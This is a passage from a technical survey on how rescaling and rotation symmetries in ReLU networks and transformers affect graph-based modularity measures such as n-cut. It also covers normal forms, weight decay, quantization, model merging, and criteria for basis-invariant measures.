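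The choice of common length can also change the n-cut and the best split. If we set the incoming norms to $\sqrt 2$, as Filan and colleagues did, the best split stays the same and its n-cut is 0.57. If we set them to $\sqrt 5$, the best split separates $\{x_1, h_1\}$ from the other four nodes, with an n-cut of 0.54. This happens because n-cut depends on the relative weights of edges in different layers, and longer incoming vectors make the first layer's edges heavier relative to the second layer's.

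The balanced form requires choosing a norm, though not a common length. Suppose a neuron has 100 incoming weights of 0.1 and one outgoing weight of 1. Both sides have Euclidean length 1, so the neuron is balanced in that norm. But the absolute values of the incoming weights add up to 10, so balancing the sums of absolute values would divide the incoming weights by about 3.2 and multiply the outgoing weight by the same factor. Since n-cut adds up absolute values, balancing those sums is arguably more natural here. Stock and colleagues also allow different layers to count more or less in the total, which gives more normal forms.

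Other fields have not found a normal form that is best in every case either. Pal and Rai study the Laplace approximation, a method for estimating how uncertain a trained network's predictions are. Across 20 rescaled copies of one network, a setting that the standard method derives from the weights varied by a factor of four. Every normal form removed this variation, but the setting still depended on $\gamma$. They could select the $\gamma$ that made the training data most probable, which was 0.25 for one network and 0.5 for three others. Modularity research has no comparable test for choosing between normal forms.

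Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) faced a similar choice in *Path-conditioned training*, where they looked for the rescaling that makes a network easiest to train. Several natural criteria, such as the smallest weights or the smallest gradient, gave the same rescaling on toy examples but not on larger models.

### Why weight decay balances neurons

One might hope that weight decay settles the matter, since its penalty on squared weights depends on how each neuron is scaled. If the incoming weights are $u$ and the outgoing weights are $v$, scaling by $c$ gives a penalty proportional to

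$$c^2\lVert u\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{c^2},$$

which is smallest when the two terms are equal. A network that minimizes the total loss must therefore have equal incoming and outgoing norms at every ReLU neuron, since otherwise rescaling could reduce the loss further. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) calls this the neural balance theorem. *PathProx* (2022) extends it to the channels of convolutional networks, and according to *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) it also holds when the penalty leaves out the biases.

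The theorem describes a minimum, and training may stop well before reaching one. How fast the norms approach each other follows from the symmetry. The data loss $L$ does not change when we scale a neuron, so its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero. At $c = 1$ this gives

$$u \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = v \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial v},$$

where $u$ now includes the bias. The data loss therefore changes $\lVert u\rVert^2$ and $\lVert v\rVert^2$ at the same rate. This is the reason that gradient flow alone preserves their difference $D$, a result that *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proved. If weight decay also shrinks every weight at rate $\lambda$, the data terms still cancel, which *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) confirms for two-layer networks. What remains is $dD/dt = -2\lambda D$, so the imbalance decays exponentially.

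This can be very slow. Filan and colleagues used an L2 coefficient of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a learning rate of 0.001 and about 19,000 training steps. With these settings, plain gradient descent would shrink $D$ by less than half a percent. But they used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, so the data terms no longer cancel exactly. The real change in $D$ could therefore be larger and need not be towards balance.

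*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) describes how the norm of a neuron's weights settles in practical training. Gradient updates tend to increase the norm and weight decay reduces it, until the two effects cancel. The incoming and outgoing norms need not be equal at that point.

Trained networks vary in how balanced they are. When Pal and Rai balanced the last layers of three ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, the uncertainty estimates barely changed, so these layers were already close to balance. In a plain convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, balancing reduced the calibration error, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.248 to 0.130. Pal and Rai call it "a fragile strategy" to rely on weight decay or batch normalization for balance.

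Weight decay partly justifies using raw weights, because a network trained for long enough with strong weight decay should have a raw graph close to the graph of its balanced form. But the clearest results for the MNIST networks come from runs without weight decay. Even a perfectly balanced network is in only one of the normal forms, and the others may group its units differently.

### Edge weights that rescaling leaves unchanged

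The alternative is to choose edge weights in which the scale cancels. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and let $\sigma_j$ be the standard deviation of neuron $j$'s activation over a dataset. We can define the edge weight as

$$e_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_i}.$$

If we scale neuron $j$ by $c$, $\sigma_j$ grows by a factor of $c$ and $w_{ij}$ shrinks by the same factor. If we scale neuron $i$ by $c$, both $w_{ij}$ and $\sigma_i$ grow by a factor of $c$. The edge weight stays the same in both cases. It is roughly the effect of a typical change in the source neuron on the target, as a fraction of a typical change in the target.

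These edge weights equal the absolute weights after rescaling every neuron to a standard deviation of 1. They are in effect another normal form, but its scale comes from the data instead of an arbitrary choice of norm. Neurons that never vary, including those that never switch on, have $\sigma = 0$, so we have to remove them first.

For the six-node network with the stronger $h_2$, suppose the inputs are independent, equally variable and always positive. The best split then separates $\{x_1, h_1\}$ from the other four nodes, with an n-cut of 0.56. This seems reasonable, because $h_2$ contributes most of the variation in both outputs. The task split, which the balanced form favoured, has an n-cut of 0.78.

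Attributions are another option. The simplest one multiplies the source's activation by the gradient of the target with respect to it. For two neurons in adjacent layers this gives $h_j w_{ij}$ whenever the target is on. The source's scale cancels, since $h_j$ grows as $w_{ij}$ shrinks, but the target's does not: scaling neuron $i$ by 10 makes all attributions to it ten times larger. To fix this, we can multiply by the gradient of the loss with respect to the target's pre-activation $z_i$, which gives

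$$h_j\, w_{ij}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}.$$

The last factor shrinks by 10 when the target grows by 10, so the product is invariant to both scales. We can then average its absolute value over the data. The edge measures importance for one particular loss, so a different loss would give a different graph. Interaction graphs built from integrated gradients, discussed later, develop this idea further.

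A third approach uses only the weights. A path product is the product of the weights along a path from an input to an output. Scaling a hidden neuron on the path multiplies one weight by $c$ and divides the next by $c$, so the product stays the same. Lebeurrier and colleagues use the list of all path products as a description of the network that does not depend on the arbitrary scale. The list is far too long to write down for a real network. ResNet-18, a fairly small image model, has about $10^{53}$ paths.

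A graph does not need the full list. We can weight each edge by the sum of the absolute path products that pass through it, which is

$$F_j\,|w_{ij}|\,B_i,$$

where $F_j$ is the sum over all partial paths from the inputs to $j$, and $B_i$ is the sum over all partial paths from $i$ to the outputs. One forward and one backward pass with absolute weights give every $F$ and $B$. An edge into a neuron with no outgoing weights gets weight zero, because no path through it reaches an output. This removes the problem of superfluous neurons with large incoming weights. (The version based on standard deviations does not, because such a neuron can still vary a lot.) On the other hand, path products ignore the data, so they count paths whose contributions cancel and paths that include neurons which are never on together.

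In the same six-node network, the lowest n-cut with path-based edges is 0.89, and two different splits achieve it. With these edges the network has hardly any modular structure, because 90% of the total path weight goes through $h_2$. Invariance alone therefore doesn't single out one graph. Researchers still have to choose what an edge should mean, and they can argue about that choice on its merits.

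### Clustering by activations

Some researchers avoid weights and group neurons that behave alike. Hod and colleagues tried this alongside their weight-based graph. They set the edge weight between two neurons to the squared Spearman correlation of the neurons' pre-activations, which depends only on how each neuron ranks the inputs. Multiplying a neuron's pre-activations by a positive number does not change this ranking, so the graph is invariant to rescaling.

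They then tested whether the groups had distinct functions. For example, they switched off each group's neurons in one layer and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from switching off 19 random sets of the same size. Groups from the two kinds of graph did about equally well overall, although results for individual networks varied. On MNIST, the weight-based groups of an MLP were more often unusually important, while on CIFAR-10, the correlation-based groups more often had an image feature that excited the whole group.

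If arbitrary scale had badly distorted the weight-based groups, one might expect them to do clearly worse. They did not, which is mild evidence that scale is a manageable problem in ordinary trained networks. The evidence is indirect because the two graphs also differ in other ways. A scale-corrected weight graph would be a better comparison.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, provide a more direct comparison. They grouped the neurons within each hidden layer of 249 small MNIST networks by maximizing Newman's $Q$, using four measures of how similar two neurons are:

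- the covariance of their activations;
- how similarly they respond to small changes in the input;
- how similarly they affect the network's outputs;
- how strongly they interact in their effect on the loss, measured by second derivatives.

Scaling neurons $i$ and $j$ by $c_i$ and $c_j$ multiplies the first two measures by $c_i c_j$ and divides the other two by it. Lange and colleagues also computed a normalized version of each measure, $S_{ij}/\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$, mainly to keep a few highly variable neurons from dominating the score. The scaling factors cancel in this version, so it is also invariant to rescaling.

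On average, normalizing had little effect on which neurons were grouped together, though it mattered more for the two output-based measures under strong L1 or L2 regularization. In these networks, the choice between input-based and output-based measures mattered far more than scale. The two input-based measures produced groups largely unrelated to those from the two output-based measures, and the difference was slightly larger in untrained networks.

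Lange and colleagues also found that dropout raised $Q$ more than any other regularizer, apparently because it turned neurons into near-copies of each other. They suggest this may explain why dropout lowered n-cut in the networks of Filan and colleagues. No correction for scale would remove this effect, because the copies are a real feature of the trained network, but the effect has little to do with dividing a task into parts.

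### Scoring one weight matrix at a time

Golechha and colleagues measure the share of a matrix's squared weight that lies inside clusters. Multiplying a whole layer by a constant changes n-cut but not this score, because the score is divided by the matrix's own total. Rescaling single neurons does change it, because it is an average of the neurons' own inside shares, weighted by each neuron's total squared weight. Suppose a layer has two neurons with equal incoming norms and inside shares of 0.9 and 0.5. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 3 raises the incoming matrix's score from 0.70 to 0.86.

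The first neuron now counts for less in the outgoing matrix. If its outgoing weights also have a share of 0.9 and the second neuron's have 0.5, the outgoing score falls to 0.54, and the average over both matrices stays at 0.70. But if the outgoing shares are 0.5 and 0.9, the outgoing score rises to 0.86 too. Training that rewards the score could therefore raise it by rescaling neurons that are well separated on one side and tangled on the other. Golechha and colleagues describe no correction for this.

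Rescaling has a limited effect, since an average can never exceed the largest share of any single neuron. When they fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a small language model, to score highly with two clusters, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.98, so at least some of its neurons must have become almost completely separated. Pythia also uses GELU, which does not allow exact rescaling. Some of their other evidence does not depend on scale. On CIFAR-10, they repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to recognizing a given class, and the ordinary network kept on average 61% more parameters than the one trained for modularity. Removing a connection has the same effect on the output whatever the scale of the neurons it joins.

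Reordering neurons does not affect the modularity score if a clustering algorithm finds the groups. For training, however, Golechha and colleagues use fixed blocks of neighbouring neurons, so an existing network's score depends on the order in which its neurons are stored. Training can adapt the weights to the blocks, but the starting score is a poor measure of how modular the network already was.

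They also applied the measure to a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, including its attention matrices. Those matrices allow rotations that mix units, and rescaling individual units cannot undo those rotations.

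## Rotations of the residual stream and of attention heads

Rotations that mix units are possible in a transformer because much of its information passes through vectors that no elementwise function acts on. The argument that restricts ReLU layers to permutations and rescalings does not apply to these vectors.

### How layers read from and write to the stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of $d$ numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. An embedding matrix supplies the vector's starting value. The layers then alternate between attention, which moves information from one token to another, and MLPs, which process each token separately. Each layer reads the vector through one or more matrices and adds its output to the vector through another. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for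 every possible next token.

Leaving out normalization for now, an MLP layer with activation function $\phi$ changes the stream vector $x$ to

$$x + W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose we describe the stream in new coordinates, $x' = Mx$, for some invertible matrix $M$. If we replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}M^{-1}$, the layer reads what it read before, because $W_{\text{in}}M^{-1}Mx = W_{\text{in}}x$. If we also replace $W_{\text{out}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ with $MW_{\text{out}}$ and $Mb_{\text{out}}$, the layer writes its output in the new coordinates. Making the corresponding changes to every layer, the embedding and the unembedding leaves the network's function unchanged.

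All layers must use the same $M$, since each layer's output is added to what earlier layers wrote. *ARO* (2026) describes this as a coupling across the entire network, from the embeddings to the output head. $M$ can otherwise be any invertible matrix. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) concludes that, based on the architecture alone, the stream's individual coordinates should have no particular meaning.

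### What normalization allows

Real transformers normalize the stream before each layer reads it, and this reduces the freedom. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \mathrm{diag}(g)\,\frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2}.$$

If we set the gains aside, the reading matrices can undo $M$ only if there is a matrix $N$ with

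$$\frac{Mx}{\mathrm{rms}(Mx)} = N\,\frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)} \quad \text{for every non-zero } x.$$

Then $Mx$ and $Nx$ always point in the same direction, which is possible only if $N$ is a multiple of $M$. The ratio of $\mathrm{rms}(Mx)$ to $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ must therefore be the same for every $x$, so $M$ is a positive number times an orthogonal matrix $Q$. Orthogonal matrices, which satisfy $Q^\top Q = I$, preserve lengths and angles and include reflections as well as rotations.

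The positive number adds a small freedom to rescale the stream. If every matrix that writes to the stream becomes ten times larger, normalization removes the factor, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The reading matrices stay the same, so all the writing edges in the graph become ten times heavier relative to the reading edges.

The gains generally do not commute with a rotation because each one scales a single coordinate. They can be folded into the weights first by replacing each reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ and setting the gains to 1. *PrismQuant* (2026) describes the full procedure for a current model. Once the gains are folded in, the weights absorb the rotation completely and the model needs no extra computation. Folding matters for the graph even without a rotation. Doubling one gain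 and halving the weights that read that coordinate leaves the function unchanged, so a graph of raw reading weights depends on an arbitrary scale for every coordinate.

LayerNorm, the older alternative, first subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates. This amounts to multiplying by $C = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the all-ones direction, so LayerNorm does not commute with every rotation. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) solve this by multiplying the embedding and every writing matrix by $C$, which keeps the stream's mean at zero. LayerNorm then reduces to RMSNorm with some constants that the neighbouring weights can absorb, so any rotation of the stream, with the weights adjusted to match,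 leaves the network's output unchanged.

Mean subtraction also creates a freedom that RMSNorm models lack. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that the subtraction removes the all-ones component from every input. If every layer reads the stream through LayerNorm, we can therefore add the same number to all of a neuron's outgoing weights without changing the model's output. For example, a neuron that writes to four stream coordinates with weights 1, 0, 0 and 0 could equally have weights 6, 5, 5 and 5. In the graph, it would then have four connections of similar strength instead of one. Multiplying by $C$ removes this freedom too, because it sets the mean of each neuron's outgoing weights to zero. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) finds that the hidden vectors of trained models have no large component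 in the all-ones direction, even in models that use RMSNorm, so the subtraction seems to discard little in practice.

Folding works only if the gains are fixed. *SoloQ* (2026) studies diffusion language models, some of which use an adaptive LayerNorm whose parameters vary while the model runs. In models with adaptive LayerNorm, fixed weights cannot generally absorb a rotation of the residual stream.

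### Two signals in a rotated stream

A small example shows what a rotation does to the neuron graph. Neurons $a_1$ and $a_2$ each send one signal, to later neurons $b_1$ and $b_2$ respectively, through a two-dimensional stream with coordinates $s_1$ and $s_2$. In the simplest version, $a_1$ writes only to $s_1$ and $b_1$ reads only from $s_1$, while $a_2$ writes only to $s_2$ and $b_2$ reads only from $s_2$, all with weight 1. The writing and reading matrices are both the identity. The graph has four edges and two disconnected parts, so its best two-way n-cut is 0.

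Now suppose we rotate the stream by 45 degrees. The writing matrix becomes

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the reading matrix becomes $R^\top$. Their product $R^\top R$ is still the identity, so $b_1$ still receives exactly the signal from $a_1$ and nothing from $a_2$. But every neuron now connects to both stream coordinates, and all eight edges have weight 0.71. The best n-cut is 1.0, which means that half of the edge weight attached to each group leaves it. Newman's $Q$ falls from 0.5 to 0.

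The graph no longer shows which neuron sends its signal where. The correct split, $\{a_1, s_1, b_1\}$ against $\{a_2, s_2, b_2\}$, has an n-cut of 1.0, but so does the split that puts $a_1$ with $b_2$. In the network, the signal from $a_2$ reaches $b_1$ along two paths, whose contributions of −0.5 and 0.5 cancel. The graph uses absolute values, so it shows two connections where the network has none overall.

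Smaller rotations have smaller but not negligible effects. At an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 45 degrees, the correct split has an n-cut of $2\sin\theta/(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$, which is already 0.30 at 10 degrees.

None of the corrections for scale helps. In both versions, every neuron's weight vector has length 1 and every stream coordinate has equal incoming and outgoing norms, so both are already in balanced form. Weight decay penalizes both equally, since a rotation preserves the sum of squared weights. Comparing the rotated network with shuffled copies of itself doesn't help either, since they all have the same graph.

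### Rotating a trained model

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested the symmetry on a trained language model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. Their version of RMSNorm had one learned gain for all coordinates, so they did not need to fold separate gains into the weights. They drew a random orthogonal matrix and multiplied it or its transpose into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream.

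The original model had a test loss of about 3.02 nats per token, a measure of how much probability it gives to the correct next token. The rotations made the loss slightly worse on average, but the differences, which Elhage and colleagues call "absolutely tiny", were much smaller than those between models trained from different random starts. They come from rounding, since the rotations would not change the loss in exact arithmetic. In a similar check at higher precision, *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) finds agreement to about $10^{-14}$, and confirms that a rotation changes the function if the weights do not absorb it.

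A rotation in 1,280 dimensions has 818,560 free parameters, only about 0.4% of the number of weights in the model. But every weight matrix in a transformer reads from or writes to the residual stream, so one rotation can change every edge in the graph. The test shows that the model's output does not depend on the choice of axes. Training can still treat the axes differently, and trained models do favour some coordinates, for reasons covered in the discussion of privileged bases.

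### Inside an attention head

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own small internal space of $d_h$ dimensions, often 64 or 128. For each token $i$, a head computes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. The score for how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ is the inner product of the query of $i$ and the key of $j$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to 1 over $j$. The head then averages the values with these weights and writes the result to the stream:

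$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j.$$

The averaging mixes tokens but never mixes or bends the value coordinates. Only the product $W_O W_V$ therefore matters, and we can replace $W_V$ with $RW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$ for any invertible $R$. The scores have the same structure, since

$$(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j.$$

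Replacing $W_Q$ with $RW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(R^{-1})^\top W_K$ leaves every attention score the same. This standard design has no normalization inside the head, so $R$ need not be orthogonal and can stretch or shear the internal space as well as rotate it. Each head can use its own $R$ for queries and keys, and a separate one for values. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the biases can also absorb the change when $R$ is a rotation.

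*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) explains that these changes and reordering the heads are essentially the only ones that leave the function computed by an attention layer unchanged. The result requires all the matrices to have full rank and no two heads in a layer to have the same query-key product. Almost all settings of the weights meet these conditions. These symmetries are better understood for attention heads than for deep ReLU networks.

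This much freedom makes a graph of head-internal coordinates almost meaningless. Any head's full-rank value matrix, even one with random weights, has a singular value decomposition $W_V = U\,[S \;\; 0]\,V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal and invertible. If we rotate the stream by $V^\top$ and choose $R = S^{-1}U^\top$, the value matrix becomes $[I \;\; 0]$. Each internal coordinate then reads from exactly one stream coordinate, with weight 1, so this part of the graph is as modular as it could be. A single attention matrix can therefore have a high modularity score even if the network has no modular structure. All layers share the stream rotation, so the same construction does not in general work for every head at once.

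#### Rotary encoding and shared keys

Most recent language models use rotary position encoding, which restricts how queries and keys can be transformed without changing the attention scores. It rotates pairs of internal coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position. The score for tokens at positions $m$ and $n$ then has an extra matrix between the query and the key, which depends on the distance between the tokens. Our matrix $R$ cancels only if it commutes with this matrix for every distance. Tran and colleagues prove that $R$ can then only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head with 128 internal dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128.

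Rotary encoding is not applied to values, so it does not restrict the choice of coordinates for them. The older sinusoidal encoding does not restrict the coordinates of queries and keys either, because it adds position information to the input before the input reaches the head.

In many models, several query heads also share one set of keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention. All the heads in a group must then use the same $R$ for their values, so there are fewer independent changes (*GaugeQuant*, 2026). Having more heads also reduces the freedom. In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) calculates that the redundant share of the parameters falls from a half with one head to $1/(2H)$ with $H$ heads of the usual size, or about 4% with 12 heads.

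### Compression and quantization

Engineers use these symmetries to reduce the compute needed to run models, which is further evidence that the symmetries hold at scale. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al.) rotates the stream so that its coordinates line up with the directions in which the activations vary most, then deletes the coordinates that vary least. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, so only the deletion reduces accuracy. The best directions differ between layers, so the method uses a different rotation for each block and adds a small matrix to the residual connection around the block to convert one set of coordinates into the next.

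Removing 25% of Llama-2 70B in this way preserved 96% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks, and 99% after brief further training. In the same study, deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norm in the original coordinates raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from single digits into the thousands after only a few deletions. The comparison is not entirely even, since the first method uses activations to choose directions and the second uses only weights. Still, it suggests that the original stream coordinates are poor units for decomposing this kind of network.

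Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, for example four, which allow only 16 different values. A few very large coordinates make this difficult, because the 16 values must then cover a wide range, with large gaps between them. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the stream with a matrix whose entries all have the same magnitude, which spreads each large value over all the coordinates. With four bits throughout, Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its accuracy, and its perplexity rose by at most 0.47.

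The method also shows the limits of the symmetry. The weights can absorb the rotation of the residual stream and part of the rotation inside attention heads. But the hidden neurons of the MLPs come after an elementwise function, and rotary encoding separates the queries and keys from their weight matrices, so the model has to compute the rotations in both places at run time. For a 70-billion-parameter model with four-bit weights and activations, *SpinQuant* (2024), which learns its rotations through training, reports an average accuracy of 61.0% with only the rotations that weights can absorb and 71.0% with run-time rotations added. GPTQ, which uses no rotations, reached 35.5%.

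*ThinQuant* (2026) learns a rotation for a very large model, Llama-3.1-405B, in just over two hours on a single GPU. The best rotation depends on the purpose. On the small model Qwen3-1.7B, *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) finds that a learned rotation improved perplexity from 10.86 to 10.62 but lowered accuracy on a retrieval test by 3.6 percentage points. All rotations are equivalent before rounding, and they differ afterwards only because rounding acts on single coordinates. The neuron graph has the same problem, since taking the absolute value of each weight also acts on single coordinates.

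### Merging separately trained models

Model merging combines two trained networks by averaging their weights. This usually fails if the networks started from different random weights, since the same position in each network may compute something different. One remedy is to make one network's weights resemble the other's without changing the function it computes. How well this works indicates how much of the difference between two training runs is due to symmetry alone.

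Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, tested this for the stream rotation in six-layer models. They measured the loss barrier, which is the furthest the loss rises above a linear interpolation between its two end values as the weights move in a straight line from one setting to another. The table gives the barrier in two cases. For the stream coordinates, they allowed only permutations in the first case and also rotations in the second. They matched the order of the heads and MLP neurons in both.

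| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Small GPT-2, books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Learned, stream permuted | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| From weights alone, stream rotated | 0.36 | 1.57 |

Rotations removed the barrier completely for the vision models and most of it for the language models. The rotation found from weights alone was close to arbitrary, with angles spread almost evenly over the full circle. If this holds generally, coordinate 17 of the stream in one training run has no counterpart in another, and groups of coordinates from two runs can't be compared directly. However, the learned rotations were fitted to lower the loss between the two models, which may make the models seem more alike than they are. On the language models, a rotation found from weights alone did no better than learned permutations.

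Aligning the coordinates inside attention heads also matters. Tran and colleagues retrained the first attention layer of six-layer models several times and tried to connect the resulting models. Matching only the order of the heads left 62% to 91% of the loss barrier, and aligning each head's internal coordinates reduced this to 7% to 12%. When they retrained whole models, they could remove the barrier on small datasets but not on ImageNet or several large text datasets. Either those models differ by more than these symmetries, or the algorithm did not find the right alignment.

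The gains for practical merging are more modest. Zhang and colleagues rotated each head of one model to match the other before merging. For two vision transformers on CIFAR-10, plain averaging gave 7.6% accuracy without the rotation and 10.2% with it, while guessing would give 10%. The best merging method improved from 32.1% to 32.5%. The largest gain was for a language model, whose score for recognizing names in an unfamiliar dataset rose from 10.8 to 23.3.

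*Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) gives a reason why rotating before averaging may not be enough. Multiplying the separate averages of $W_O$ and $W_V$ produces cross terms that have no meaning in either model, because they apply one model's output matrix to the other model's values. The paper therefore directly merges the products $W_O W_V$ and $W_Q^\top W_K$, which do not depend on a head's internal coordinates.

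People can use the same freedom to make models harder to compare. *Model Unmerging* (2025) inserts invertible matrices into a model's heads, which leaves what the model computes unchanged but prevents anyone from usefully merging it with others. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) warns that rotating a copied model can hide its origin from most comparisons of weights, although one of the paper's tests still detects the copy. Anyone could alter a model's modularity score in the same way without reducing its performance.

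### Which nodes of the graph are affected

A neuron graph of a transformer has several kinds of node, and the exact changes differ between them.

| Node | Exact changes, besides reordering |
|---|---|
| Stream coordinate | One rotation and one overall scale, shared by the whole network |
| Value coordinate in a head | Any invertible map within the head |
| Query or key coordinate, no rotary encoding | Any invertible map within the head |
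| Query or key coordinate, rotary encoding | Rotation and scaling within each pair |
| MLP hidden neuron | Rescaling for ReLU and for the linear branch of SwiGLU, none for GELU |

The row for stream coordinates assumes that the gains have been folded in and that any LayerNorm has been rewritten as RMSNorm. Reordering is more limited in two rows, because rotary encoding fixes the order of the coordinate pairs and the stream coordinates must have the same order in every layer.

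Stream coordinates and head-internal coordinates are therefore unsuitable as nodes in a graph meant to describe the function the network computes. A rotation replaces them with mixtures of the old ones, so no relabelling carries the old groups over to the new network. The definition of an equivariant partition used for permutations does not apply to these nodes.

Rotating the residual stream changes the individual weights into and out of an MLP hidden neuron, but not the neuron's activation on any input. Once the gains are folded in, rotation also preserves the lengths of the neuron's input and output vectors and their angles with those of other neurons. In the two-signal example, the output vector of $a_1$ has an inner product of 1 with the input vector of $b_1$ and 0 with that of $b_2$ at every angle of rotation. These inner products, called virtual weights, still separate the two signals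 when the graph of individual weights no longer can.

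## What a basis-invariant modularity measure must satisfy

Virtual weights keep their values when the residual stream rotates, but invariance alone does not make a good measure. A score that gave every network the same number would also be invariant. A good measure must distinguish modular networks from entangled ones in a way that reflects what the networks compute.

In *Selection Theorems*, a sequence of forum posts written with Lucius Bushnaq and Avery, Callum McDougall (2022) tried to write down such constraints before looking for a formula. According to the post "What Is The True Name of Modularity?", a measure should score a particular division into modules and give sensible results in extreme cases. It should also allow modules to contain smaller modules, and depend on the flow of information rather than the architecture.

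*Axioms for graph clustering quality functions* (2013), by van Laarhoven and Marchiori, is a precedent from network science. It proposes six properties for scores of graph divisions, including continuity and richness. Richness means that any division can be the best one for some choice of edge weights. However, these axioms apply to a given graph, and weight symmetries change the graph.

### The requirements

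Let $\theta$ be a network's weights and biases, and let $P$ be a division of its units into $k$ modules. $M(\theta, P)$ is the score of that division, where lower means more modular, as with n-cut. $M^*(\theta)$ is the lowest score of any division. A symmetry $g$ turns $\theta$ into $g\theta$ and carries the division $P$ along to $gP$. A good measure should then satisfy five requirements:

1. Invariance: $M^*(g\theta) = M^*(\theta)$ for every $g$ in a declared symmetry group.
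2. Equivariance: if $P$ is a best division of $\theta$, then $gP$ is a best division of $g\theta$.
3. Sensible extremes: $k$ subnetworks that never influence each other get the best possible score, and some networks get a bad one.
4. Stability: a change that is only approximately a symmetry changes $M^*$ only slightly.
5. Dependence on computation: the score reflects what the network does on data, including the effects of its biases.

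Invariance and equivariance both follow if $M(g\theta, gP) = M(\theta, P)$ for every division $P$. Requiring only the best score to be invariant is too weak, because the grouping can still change. When we mixed two synchronized neurons in the six-node network, the lowest n-cut barely changed, but one hidden neuron moved to a different group.

Researchers have to declare the group because it depends on the architecture. It contains all rotations for RMSNorm models, but only those that keep the all-ones vector fixed for a LayerNorm model in its original form. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) states the same criterion for statistics computed from activations.

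Any baseline that a measure uses must also transform consistently under rotation. Karasan tested a method that counts the important directions in a set of activations by comparing the variances along its principal directions with those of a shuffled reference. The shuffle rearranges each coordinate's values across tokens independently, so a rotation changes the reference but leaves the real variances unchanged. Across five language models, three kinds of text and five rotations per model, the count changed for a median of 79% of texts. The resulting score determines a yes-or-no decision about whether a text contains the evidence for an answer, and this decision changed for a median of 26% of texts. In a matched control, repeating the shuffles with a new random seed changed none of 1,200 decisions.

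Karasan also proves that no reference built from the activations alone can keep every coordinate's distribution of values, transform consistently under all rotations, and remove the correlations between coordinates at once. The shuffled copies used with n-cut similarly depend on the axes, because shuffling rearranges individual weights. A reference of random Gaussian numbers with the same total variance has the same distribution in every direction, but it does not match each coordinate's original distribution.

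### Modules as subspaces

Because a rotation of the stream mixes its coordinates, modules there cannot be sets of coordinates, but they can be subspaces. A division then splits a layer's activation space $V$ into

$$V = V_1 \oplus V_2 \oplus \dots \oplus V_k,$$

which means that every activation vector is a unique sum of one part from each subspace. A rotation $g$ carries this to $gV_1, \dots, gV_k$. In the two-signal example, the modules of the stream are its two axes before the 45-degree rotation and the two diagonals afterwards. A set of neurons is the special case of a subspace spanned by some of the axes.

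The 2022 post makes this suggestion near its end, in response to polysemantic neurons, and describes the idea as being in its infancy. However, features in superposition outnumber a layer's dimensions, so they cannot all have separate subspaces that add up in this way, and modules would have to overlap.

### Extremes and near-symmetries

The 2022 post calls a network perfectly modular if its modules exchange nothing, and perfectly anti-modular if no division separates the computation better than any other. It excludes the trivial division into a single module, because allowing it would make every network perfectly modular.

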